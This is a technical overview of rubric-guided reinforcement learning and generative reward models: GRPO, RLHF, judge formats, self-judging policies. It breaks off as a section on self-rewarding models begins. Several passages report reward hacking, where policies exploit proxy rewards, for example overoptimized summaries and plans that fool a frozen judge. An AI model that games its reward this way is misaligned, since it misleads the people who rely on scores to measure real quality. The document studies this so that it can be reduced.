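# Generative reward models with the policy as judge, and rubric-guided reinforcement learning

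## Training language models when no program can check the answer

Rubric-guided reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks such as medical advice, research plans and essays, where no program can tell a good response from a bad one. The model writes a response, and a language model acting as judge writes an evaluation of it, often against a list of criteria made for that prompt. The training algorithm then converts the evaluation into a numerical reward. The judge is a separate model in many systems, but in others it is the model being trained, as with the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The approach, most of its vocabulary and many of its problems come from two older methods, training against a program that checks answers and training against a network that predicts human preferences.

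### Checkable and hard-to-verify tasks

A competition math problem usually has one correct answer, often a single number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that relies on this. The model had to put its final answer in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. A deterministic program of this kind is called a checker, and training on its output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With rewards for correctness and formatting alone, an early version of the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

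Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the company Scale AI built a medical training set for *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. It then recommends only about 150, because correcting the imbalance too fast has its own risks.

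A checker that searched for "780" would reward a response that stops at the formula and recommends the whole dose. A checker that searched for "150" would pass a response that names the dose without a reason or a warning, and it might fail a careful response that gives a range. This is a hard-to-verify task. No checker can decide whether a response is good, because quality depends on several things at once and a good response can take many forms. The arithmetic is still right or wrong, and a doctor could say a lot about which responses are safe, so quality isn't a matter of taste. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, connects this limit to models' uneven progress, which has been quick on tasks with checkable outcomes and less uniform on the rest.

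### Policy, rollouts and reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A response sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout. In tasks with tools, a rollout can also be a whole sequence of actions. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable.

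A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a difficult prompt and poor on an easy one, so algorithms compare each reward with a baseline and learn from the difference, the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early work with language models, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which must learn to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for rollout $i$

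$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four rollouts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update raises the probability of every token in the first rollout and lowers the probability of every token in the last. A clipping rule limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability in one update. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

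Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects. A correct rollout gets an advantage of about 3.9 if it is the only correct one in sixteen, but only 1 if eight are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose rewards vary little, and mentions a proposal to drop the division. Without it, however, a rare success on a hard question counts for less. When the reward comes from a judge, GRPO can also amplify small and perhaps accidental differences in scores into a full-strength training signal. Scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, for instance, produce exactly the advantages of the example above. If all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group.

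### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GRPO needs a reward, which can come from any source. For tasks without a checker, the traditional source is human preference, used through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Both projects began with a model already trained on human-written examples and went through three steps.

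People first compare responses. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data are noisy.

The second step fits a scalar reward model to the comparisons. This is a language model whose last layer has made way for one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, with no written reasoning. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

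$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choices people actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the preference probability is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. Had the person chosen the other response, the probability would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, and training would adjust the two scores much more strongly. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

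In the third step, the policy produces rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the policy. The score comes with a deduction. For the summarization project, the full reward was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the deduction is called the KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.23 of its reward.

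The researchers said the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing and keeps rollouts similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted somewhat. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already shown that policies with a larger KL divergence from the starting model received more reward but wrote less natural text.

GRPO in its original form moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, which keeps the advantage formula simpler. DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient of 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1, and during R1's training it also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Some recent work omits the penalty altogether, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where the reward comes from a rule-based checker. That seems reasonable, since a learned reward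 model can become less accurate when the policy's style drifts, but a rule that compares answers doesn't.

RLHF worked well enough to become standard. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Training optimizes a proxy reward, which stands in for quality because nobody can compute quality itself. Under strong optimization, a policy learns to produce outputs that the proxy reward scores higher than their quality deserves. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving quality as intended, or while making quality worse. Overoptimization is the phase of training when the proxy reward still rises but real quality falls.

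The summarization researchers optimized a series of policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the overoptimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Many of its other summaries followed the same pattern, including a closing "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, but no labeler had asked for this style. The policy had learned it because the reward model happened to give it high scores.

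Tracing the whole curve with human labels is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a model play the human part. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and its score counted as true quality by definition. The three researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined as optimization went on. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

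$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. In their runs $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the advantage of a larger proxy showed up in $\beta$. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

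The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have, and it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a law for the effect of the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. They derived the law from a simplified model in which each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and it fit closely in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The KL distance a policy can usefully move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to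 a million doubles that distance and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Optimizing past that distance risks fitting the proxy's errors. Collecting more human comparisons is thus an expensive way to make a reward safer to optimize.

When DeepSeek trained R1, it limited its use of learned rewards. It used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It used them for general prompts, but added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage.

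### A written judgment and a rubric

DeepSeek's method for building R1's helpfulness reward model already suggests an alternative. Its engineers used an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to compare pairs of responses. They ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They then trained a scalar reward model on these pairs to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as bare numbers.

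A language model can judge the rollouts directly during training, without an intermediate network. Such a judge is called a generative reward model (GRM). It writes an evaluation, and the training system extracts a reward from the text. The judge can work through a calculation or compare a claim with the question before giving a score, and people can read what it wrote. It is still a proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

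The other idea is to give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for evaluating responses, usually written for one prompt and usually weighted. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term to educational measurement and ask that the criteria be explicit, organized, separate from one another and open to independent checking. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. Applying the dose formula correctly and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours each carry a weight of 5. Explaining why the first correction should be partial carries 4, and saying what the base deficit indicates carries 2. A scalar reward model would combine all of this into one number. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this opacity as a main motive for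 using rubrics. A math problem with a checkable answer fits the same scheme, as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1 that a program can check.

Written judgment and rubrics often appear together, but neither requires the other. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge. In one condition the judge saw only the prompt and the response and gave a score from 1 to 10. In another it also saw the prompt's rubric and gave the same kind of score. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical questions, and o3-mini wrote those for the scientific ones. A designer can therefore use three different models to write the criteria, apply them and learn from the result, or let one model do several of these jobs.

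## How a generative reward model produces a score

A generative reward model receives a prompt, one or more responses and instructions for evaluating them, and writes an evaluation. A short program then extracts a score or a choice from the text. The form of the verdict and the number of judgments per response affect both the quality of the reward and the compute required.

### One evaluation, step by step

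*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete evaluation by DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented in April 2025. In the example, a student asks for a review of a behavioral neuroscience course that uses analogies or metaphors to explain the material. Both candidate responses compare the brain to a city. The judge first writes four weighted criteria: the depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It then finds that the first response covers the material thoroughly but that some of its metaphors could be more creative, and it rates the second response's analogies as deeper. The evaluation ends with the scores 8 and 9 in a box, which a program extracts and uses as the rewards.

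The label in the dataset also favors the second response. A scalar reward model built on the same base model scored the two responses 0.47 and 0.32, so it ranked the wrong one higher. This is only one example, and it is favorable to DeepSeek-GRM. In another example the researchers published, DeepSeek-GRM makes errors on criteria it cannot apply, such as one that requires real-time data.

In symbols, the judge samples a written evaluation $C$, and an extraction function reads off one score per response:

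$$C \sim r_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad (S_1, \dots, S_n) = f_{\text{extract}}(C).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the responses and each $S_i$ is a whole number from 1 to 10. The percentages attached to the criteria affect the scores only because the judge writes them first; they aren't used in any calculation. Since $C$ is sampled, a second run on the same response can produce a different score, whereas a scalar reward model always gives the same response the same score.

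### Scores, comparisons and token probabilities

DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise, which means it gives each response its own score. It can take several responses in one call, but in many systems a pointwise judge takes only one.

A pairwise judge reads two responses and decides which is better. Some also give scores. NVIDIA's judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so the training system has to combine each rollout's verdicts, for instance into a win rate, where a rollout that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71. *Think-RM* (2025) skips this step and computes advantages directly from the table of pairwise differences. When the judge gives only a choice, without scores, it divides the difference by the length of the judge's reasoning, on the theory that long reasoning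 often indicates a close call.

The third format uses the judge's internal probabilities. The system prompts the judge with a yes-or-no question about whether a response meets some requirement, and the reward is the probability that the next token is "yes". A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one response and 0.6 for another would usually write "yes" for both, but the probabilities still separate the two. Without written reasoning, the judge generates only one token per response. With reasoning first, it uses about as much compute as any other pointwise judgment. For pairs, the system can use the probability of the token that names the preferred response. When Liu and colleagues collected eight votes from a pairwise judge, weighting the votes by these probabilities raised its average accuracy from 67.6% to 68.1%.

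The compute needed for pointwise scoring grows in proportion to the size of the GRPO group. For pairwise scoring, it grows with the square of the group size, because a group of $G$ rollouts contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so several systems compare only some of them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the rollouts in a circle and compares each with its neighbor. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a version that picks one rollout at random and compares the rest with it, in both orders. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses knockout tournaments, which can be repeated with new pairings.

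| Method | Judge calls, 8 rollouts | Judge calls, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | 8 | 16 |
| Circle of neighbors | 8 | 16 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| One random rollout against the rest, both orders | 14 | 30 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |

A pointwise judge that needs a separate call for every criterion multiplies the first row by the number of criteria.

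*Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains judges of generated images, points out that sparse comparisons make a response's reward depend on which other responses it is compared with. In a circle, a mediocre rollout between two bad ones gets a high reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe to *Nemotron 3 Nano* but returns to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

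The number of calls is also a poor guide to running time. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to research and write long reports, with eight rollouts per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B as judge. Training took 11.5 hours with pointwise scores, 88.6 hours when the judge compared all 28 pairs, and 67.8 hours with three tournaments. Even one tournament, at seven calls per prompt, took 59.7 hours. Part of the difference is probably because each comparison puts more than one long report into the judge's input, and because a second round cannot start until the first has ended.

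On a benchmark of research reports, the five pointwise variants averaged 39.0 after the first pass through the data, compared with 46.3 for all pairs and 52.3 for three tournaments. After the second pass, the best pointwise variant (50.7) had caught up with all pairs (50.6). Three tournaments had fallen to 47.8, while four tournaments had risen from 46.3 to 55.0. Each result comes from a single training run, and the model that supplied the rewards also scored the benchmark. The scores changed too much between passes to show which format gives the best policy.

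### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Any capable language model can act as a judge if the instructions are clear, and training can improve it. If people have already labeled the better response in a pair, a program can check whether the judge's final verdict matches the label, although it can't check whether the written evaluation is sound. The judge samples several evaluations of the same pair, those whose verdict matches the label earn a reward, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes them more probable.

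*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a verdict a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen2.5-72B wrote several evaluations of each labeled example, each covering the user's demand, then the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, and finally a prediction. The researchers discarded the evaluations with wrong predictions and trained smaller judges on the rest, with an extra loss on the verdict token. *FairJudge* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward of 2 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. For numerical scores, the reward shrinks with distance from the label, so a 7 gets more than a 3 when the label is 8.

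Most labels are comparisons, because people find them easier to supply than scores. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use them to train a pointwise judge. The judge scores the preferred response $G$ times and the rejected response $G$ times, always separately. The reward for the $i$-th score of the preferred response is then

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \sigma(s_i^{\text{pref}} - s_j^{\text{rej}}),$$

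the average Bradley–Terry probability that this score beats the rejected response's scores. Suppose the preferred response received 8 and 7, and the rejected one 6 and 8. The evaluation that ended in 8 earns about 0.69 and the one that ended in 7 earns 0.50. Song and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% over the best earlier pointwise judges on three benchmarks, with a judge that needs only one call per rollout.

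All these rewards depend only on the verdict. Guessing between two responses gives the right verdict half the time, so an evaluation with bad reasons can easily get the same reward as one with good reasons.

### DeepSeek-GRM and Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues wanted a judge that writes criteria, which they call principles, to suit each thing it evaluates. A preliminary experiment suggested that good principles help but are hard to find. On difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered. When GPT-4o was the judge, its own principles made almost no difference (76.1% without them and 75.9% with them), but the filtered ones raised accuracy to 77.8%. The researchers used the correct answers to filter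 the principles, keeping those that had led to correct verdicts, so a judge still has to learn to find good principles itself.

Their training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, trains the judge to write the principles as part of its output. In the first of its two stages, an older DeepSeek model evaluated each example three times. The researchers discarded evaluations with wrong verdicts, and dropped examples the model got right all three times as too easy. For some examples, they included the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and noticed that the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its reasoning. They then trained the base model, Gemma-2-27B, to imitate the remaining 186,000 evaluations, mixed with about a million general instructions.

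The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 labeled examples, with four evaluations per example. An evaluation receives +1 if it scores the best response strictly higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise. The neuroscience evaluation, with scores of 8 and 9, would receive +1, whereas a tie at 8 would receive −1. The researchers gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a strong KL penalty instead. They tried coefficients from 0 to 0.08 and kept 0.08, which is eighty times the value DeepSeek used for R1. With weaker penalties, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks.

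They also trained other kinds of reward models on the same base, each with all the data it could use. In the benchmarks, a judge picks the better response. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE has one part with human preferences and one with answers that a program can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model (base: Gemma-2-27B) | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
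|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Generative, pairwise | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one evaluation | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 evaluations and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With a single evaluation, the generative judge leads the scalar models by about one point, and that lead comes from RMB. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, DeepSeek-GRM was right 76.1% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model was close to chance at 51.0%. The Bradley–Terry model did better on correctness. On Python problems, it was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% for DeepSeek-GRM. Writing out an evaluation evidently didn't help a judge that could not follow the code. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM's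 accuracy on the correctness part rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

Reinforcement learning after the first training stage raised the average score by 1.1 points. The gain was 2.6 points when the first stage left out the filtered evaluations. A version that wrote no principles scored 2.4 points lower.

### What voting adds

Because each evaluation is a sample, a system can draw several and combine them. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses before each evaluation, then adds up the scores each response receives. If four evaluations score two responses (8, 9), (7, 7), (9, 8) and (6, 8), the totals are 30 and 32. A total can take more values than a single score, which makes ties less likely.

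Liu and colleagues added a second filter, a scalar "meta reward model" that estimates whether an evaluation's verdict is correct. Only the half of the evaluations with the highest estimates are counted in the vote. With 8 evaluations, average accuracy was 70.6% with voting alone and 72.0% with the meta reward model. With 32, it was 71.0% and 72.8%.

The reported gains of up to 4.9 points are relative to a single sampled evaluation, which scored 67.9%. But a single evaluation that chose the most probable token at each step already scored 69.9%. Against that baseline, 32 votes gain 1.1 points, and a scalar model that rates the judge's evaluations adds another 1.8. The 27-billion-parameter judge with 32 votes also matched a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench (88.5% and 88.4%). The larger judge was not trained with reinforcement learning, however, so this isn't a clean comparison between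 voting and size.

DeepSeek had used plain voting before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the special training that DeepSeek-GRM received. The model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the best version of GPT-4o tested, at 86.7%. A majority vote over six evaluations raised the score to 89.6%, removing about a fifth of the errors. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2% on reasoning and by between two and three points on difficult chat and on safety, but stayed at 96.9% on ordinary chat.

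Majority voting over several samples makes a judge more accurate on pairs it usually gets right and less accurate on pairs it usually gets wrong. If a judge is right about a pair in 80% of its samples, the majority of five independent samples is right 94% of the time, but if it is right in only 30%, the majority is right 16% of the time. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions while training the model.

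### Newer judges and on-policy distillation

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues say that RewardBench has outdated data and too few kinds of task, and that many models have overfitted to it. Their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 91.0% on RewardBench, against 85.2% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. On their own broader benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher, with 64.4 against the judge's 60.5, but it was one of three models whose majority vote supplied that benchmark's labels.

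Later generative judges did better on correctness. In a table that Song and colleagues compiled, three pairwise judges with 32 billion parameters, J1, RM-R1 and RRM, score between 75.3% and 76.8% on the correctness part of PPE. All three learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. They score well above the older scalar Bradley–Terry model's 66.7%, although they started from different base models. On human preferences, J1 scores 66.8%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 68.3%. So far, longer reasoning has helped more with finding mistakes than with predicting human preferences.

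A general judge needs to evaluate mathematics, code and safety, but training it on one can make it worse at another. In *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge only mathematics reduced its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9%. Mixing all three kinds of data helped, but the resulting judge still did worse than specialists each trained on one kind.

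Their answer, from October 2026, is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's reactions to the student's own text. They first train three specialist judges with GRPO and the usual verdict reward, and freeze them. A new student then writes an evaluation of, say, a pair of math solutions. The math specialist reads this evaluation and computes how probable it would have found each token. The training signal for token $t$ is

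$$a_t = \log q_t - \log p_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the specialist's probability for the token and $p_t$ the student's, with a cap on extreme values. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.1, the signal is about +1.1 and the token becomes more likely. With 0.05 and 0.2 it is about −1.4. Every step of the reasoning therefore gets its own correction, and the reward no longer hangs on the last word.

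Evaluations of mathematics are long and made up 63% of the tokens, so Su and colleagues reweighted the three domains. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also gave the specialists, but not the student, a list of evaluation criteria. The student still learned to evaluate more strictly. Its average accuracy rose by 1.7 points, and its evaluations grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

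With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the distilled judge beat the mixed judge 91.5% to 89.1% on RewardBench and 69.3% to 57.8% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The three specialists together were still slightly better than the distilled judge on all four main benchmarks. With the reasoning model as the base, the distilled judge averaged 79.5% over twelve tests and the specialists averaged 79.1%.

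The training data covered only mathematics, code and safety, and the evidence for other tasks is inconsistent. In creative writing, the distilled judge was 5.3 points better than the mixed judge at finding the best of several responses, but worse on simple pairs (65.0% against 67.7%). These creative writing results are more relevant to training on hard-to-verify tasks.

### Parsing errors, bias, noise and cost

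A judge can fail to produce a readable score because it omits the box or runs out of tokens, so the system needs a rule for missing scores. Suppose it counts them as zero, and four equally good rollouts receive 8, 8, 8 and no score. GRPO then assigns advantages of 0.58 to the first three and −1.73 to the last, which trains the policy to avoid a good response. Several projects therefore train the judge to follow its output format. Song and colleagues deduct 0.5 for a violation, and Su and colleagues also use a format penalty.

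Pairwise judges can favor a response because of its position. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* has the judge read every pair in both orders and averages the scores, which doubles the judging compute. Shuffling the order requires no extra compute when the system already samples several evaluations, but with a single evaluation it only turns a consistent bias into a random one.

Judges also tend to favor long responses, but not all growth in length comes from that preference. During training for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, outputs quickly grew longer, mostly in the policy's private reasoning, which the judge was not given. NVIDIA's engineers added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others in the same group. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* kept this bonus, along with a reward for conciseness that depends on quality.

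Noise is harder to remove. A pointwise judge with ten possible scores will often give most rollouts in a group the same score, and GRPO then amplifies the few remaining differences, which may be accidental. Taking more votes helps but multiplies the number of evaluations. Comparing all pairs of 16 rollouts in both orders, with six votes each, would take 1,440 evaluations for one prompt. Even one evaluation per pair, in one order, would use more than half a million tokens if each were as long as those of Su and colleagues' final judge.

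Judging at this scale needs hardware that the rest of training also uses. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, trained policies on math problems with 128 GPUs, allowing the judge 20,000 tokens per evaluation and the policy 15,000 per response. In one common arrangement, all GPUs generate responses, then judge them, then train the policy, and many sit idle while the last few long texts finish. In another, each task has its own GPUs, and the training GPUs sit idle until enough rewards have arrived.

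Zhao and colleagues' system moves GPUs between the tasks within seconds as the work shifts. It processed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens per second as the first arrangement and 1.5 to 1.95 times as many as the second. In one comparison, it reached the same reward and math accuracy in about 30 hours instead of more than 50. The cluster still had to store and run two language models, and in three of the four pairings they tested, the judge had more parameters than the policy.

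## Using one network as both policy and judge

A policy can also judge its own rollouts, so training does not require a second model. The model writes a response when prompted with a question, and an evaluation when prompted with a question, a response and perhaps a rubric. These systems differ in which version of the weights is used for judging and in whether the evaluation tokens also receive gradient, meaning that the training algorithm computes how to change the weights to make those tokens more or less likely.

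| Arrangement | Weights that produce the reward | Tokens that receive gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | The starting policy, throughout | Responses |
| Judge refreshed between rounds | The policy from the end of the previous round | Responses |
| Judge refreshed at every step | The current policy | Responses |
| Joint training | Usually the current policy | Responses and evaluations |

### A frozen copy of the starting policy

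In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Testing every plan by carrying it out would be far too slow, so they took their grading criteria from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, read each paper and wrote as many as three research goals, each with 15 candidate criteria and a reference solution. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet cut the criteria to ten per goal and picked the best goal from each paper. The machine learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals.

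One goal is to create a framework that automatically improves the documentation of software tools, so that language models can use the tools more reliably. Some criteria in its rubric repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others appear only in the rubric, such as the requirement that the framework decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. The policy receives only the goal, while the judge also receives the rubric and the reference solution. This should make checking a plan easier than writing one, so the policy may be able to learn from a judge that is no more capable than itself.

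In each training step, the policy, a version of Qwen3-30B, writes eight plans for a goal. A frozen copy of the starting policy lists the weaknesses of each plan and then goes through the ten criteria. The researchers added the list of weaknesses because models of this size were often too lenient without it. For every criterion, the judge also checks seven general guidelines, such as whether the plan is specific and whether it uses money and effort well. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violates none of them. The reward is

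$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{satisfied criteria}}{\text{all criteria}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{format violation}].$$

A plan that satisfies seven of the ten criteria gets 0.7, or −0.3 if it is longer than 750 words. GRPO converts the eight rewards into advantages and uses them to update the policy. Only the policy's tokens receive gradient, and the evaluations are used only to compute the reward. Since the judge's weights never change, the same plan has the same expected reward throughout training.

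Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the starting model and the trained model for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans averaged 7.89 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. They thought the trained model's plan met the requirements better in 77.1% of comparisons and would lead to better research outcomes in 73.4%. But it won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear the plan was to execute and 36.4% on feasibility.

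The judge probably contributed to the low feasibility score. During training, the frozen copy rated the plans as more and more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers used as a reference judge, rated them as less so. After about step 120, only the frozen copy's overall scores kept rising steadily, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

The researchers also report that nobody carried out the plans and that experts assessed only the machine learning ones. For medicine and other sciences, the evidence comes from a jury of three language models. That jury agreed only weakly with the experts on the machine learning plans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers suggest that training may have brought out planning ability the model already had, without teaching it anything new.

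In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained with a copy of itself as judge. Its plans, graded by Claude 4 Sonnet, satisfied 12.0% of the criteria before training and 21.7% after 100 steps. With the 30-billion-parameter model as judge, the share reached 23.3% after 200 steps. The larger judge made surprisingly little difference, though the comparison is rough because the numbers of steps differed.

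A frozen copy doesn't always help. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about things like length and keywords. They chose this task because a checker can measure the true result, although the reward came from a language model with a checklist. With the starting policy as judge, the model scored 73.8% on the benchmark IFEval, against 73.9% before training. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as judge and the same checklists, it scored 82.4%. The starting policy may have been less useful as a judge because these checklists mostly restate the prompt, so they give the judge little information that the policy lacks. Goel and colleagues' judge had criteria from a finished paper. But the models and tasks also differ, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

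### A judge refreshed between rounds

A frozen judge gets no better as the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the refreshed judge, which uses the improved policy as the judge for the next round of training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and 1,630 example evaluations. The resulting model, M1, could both follow instructions and evaluate responses.

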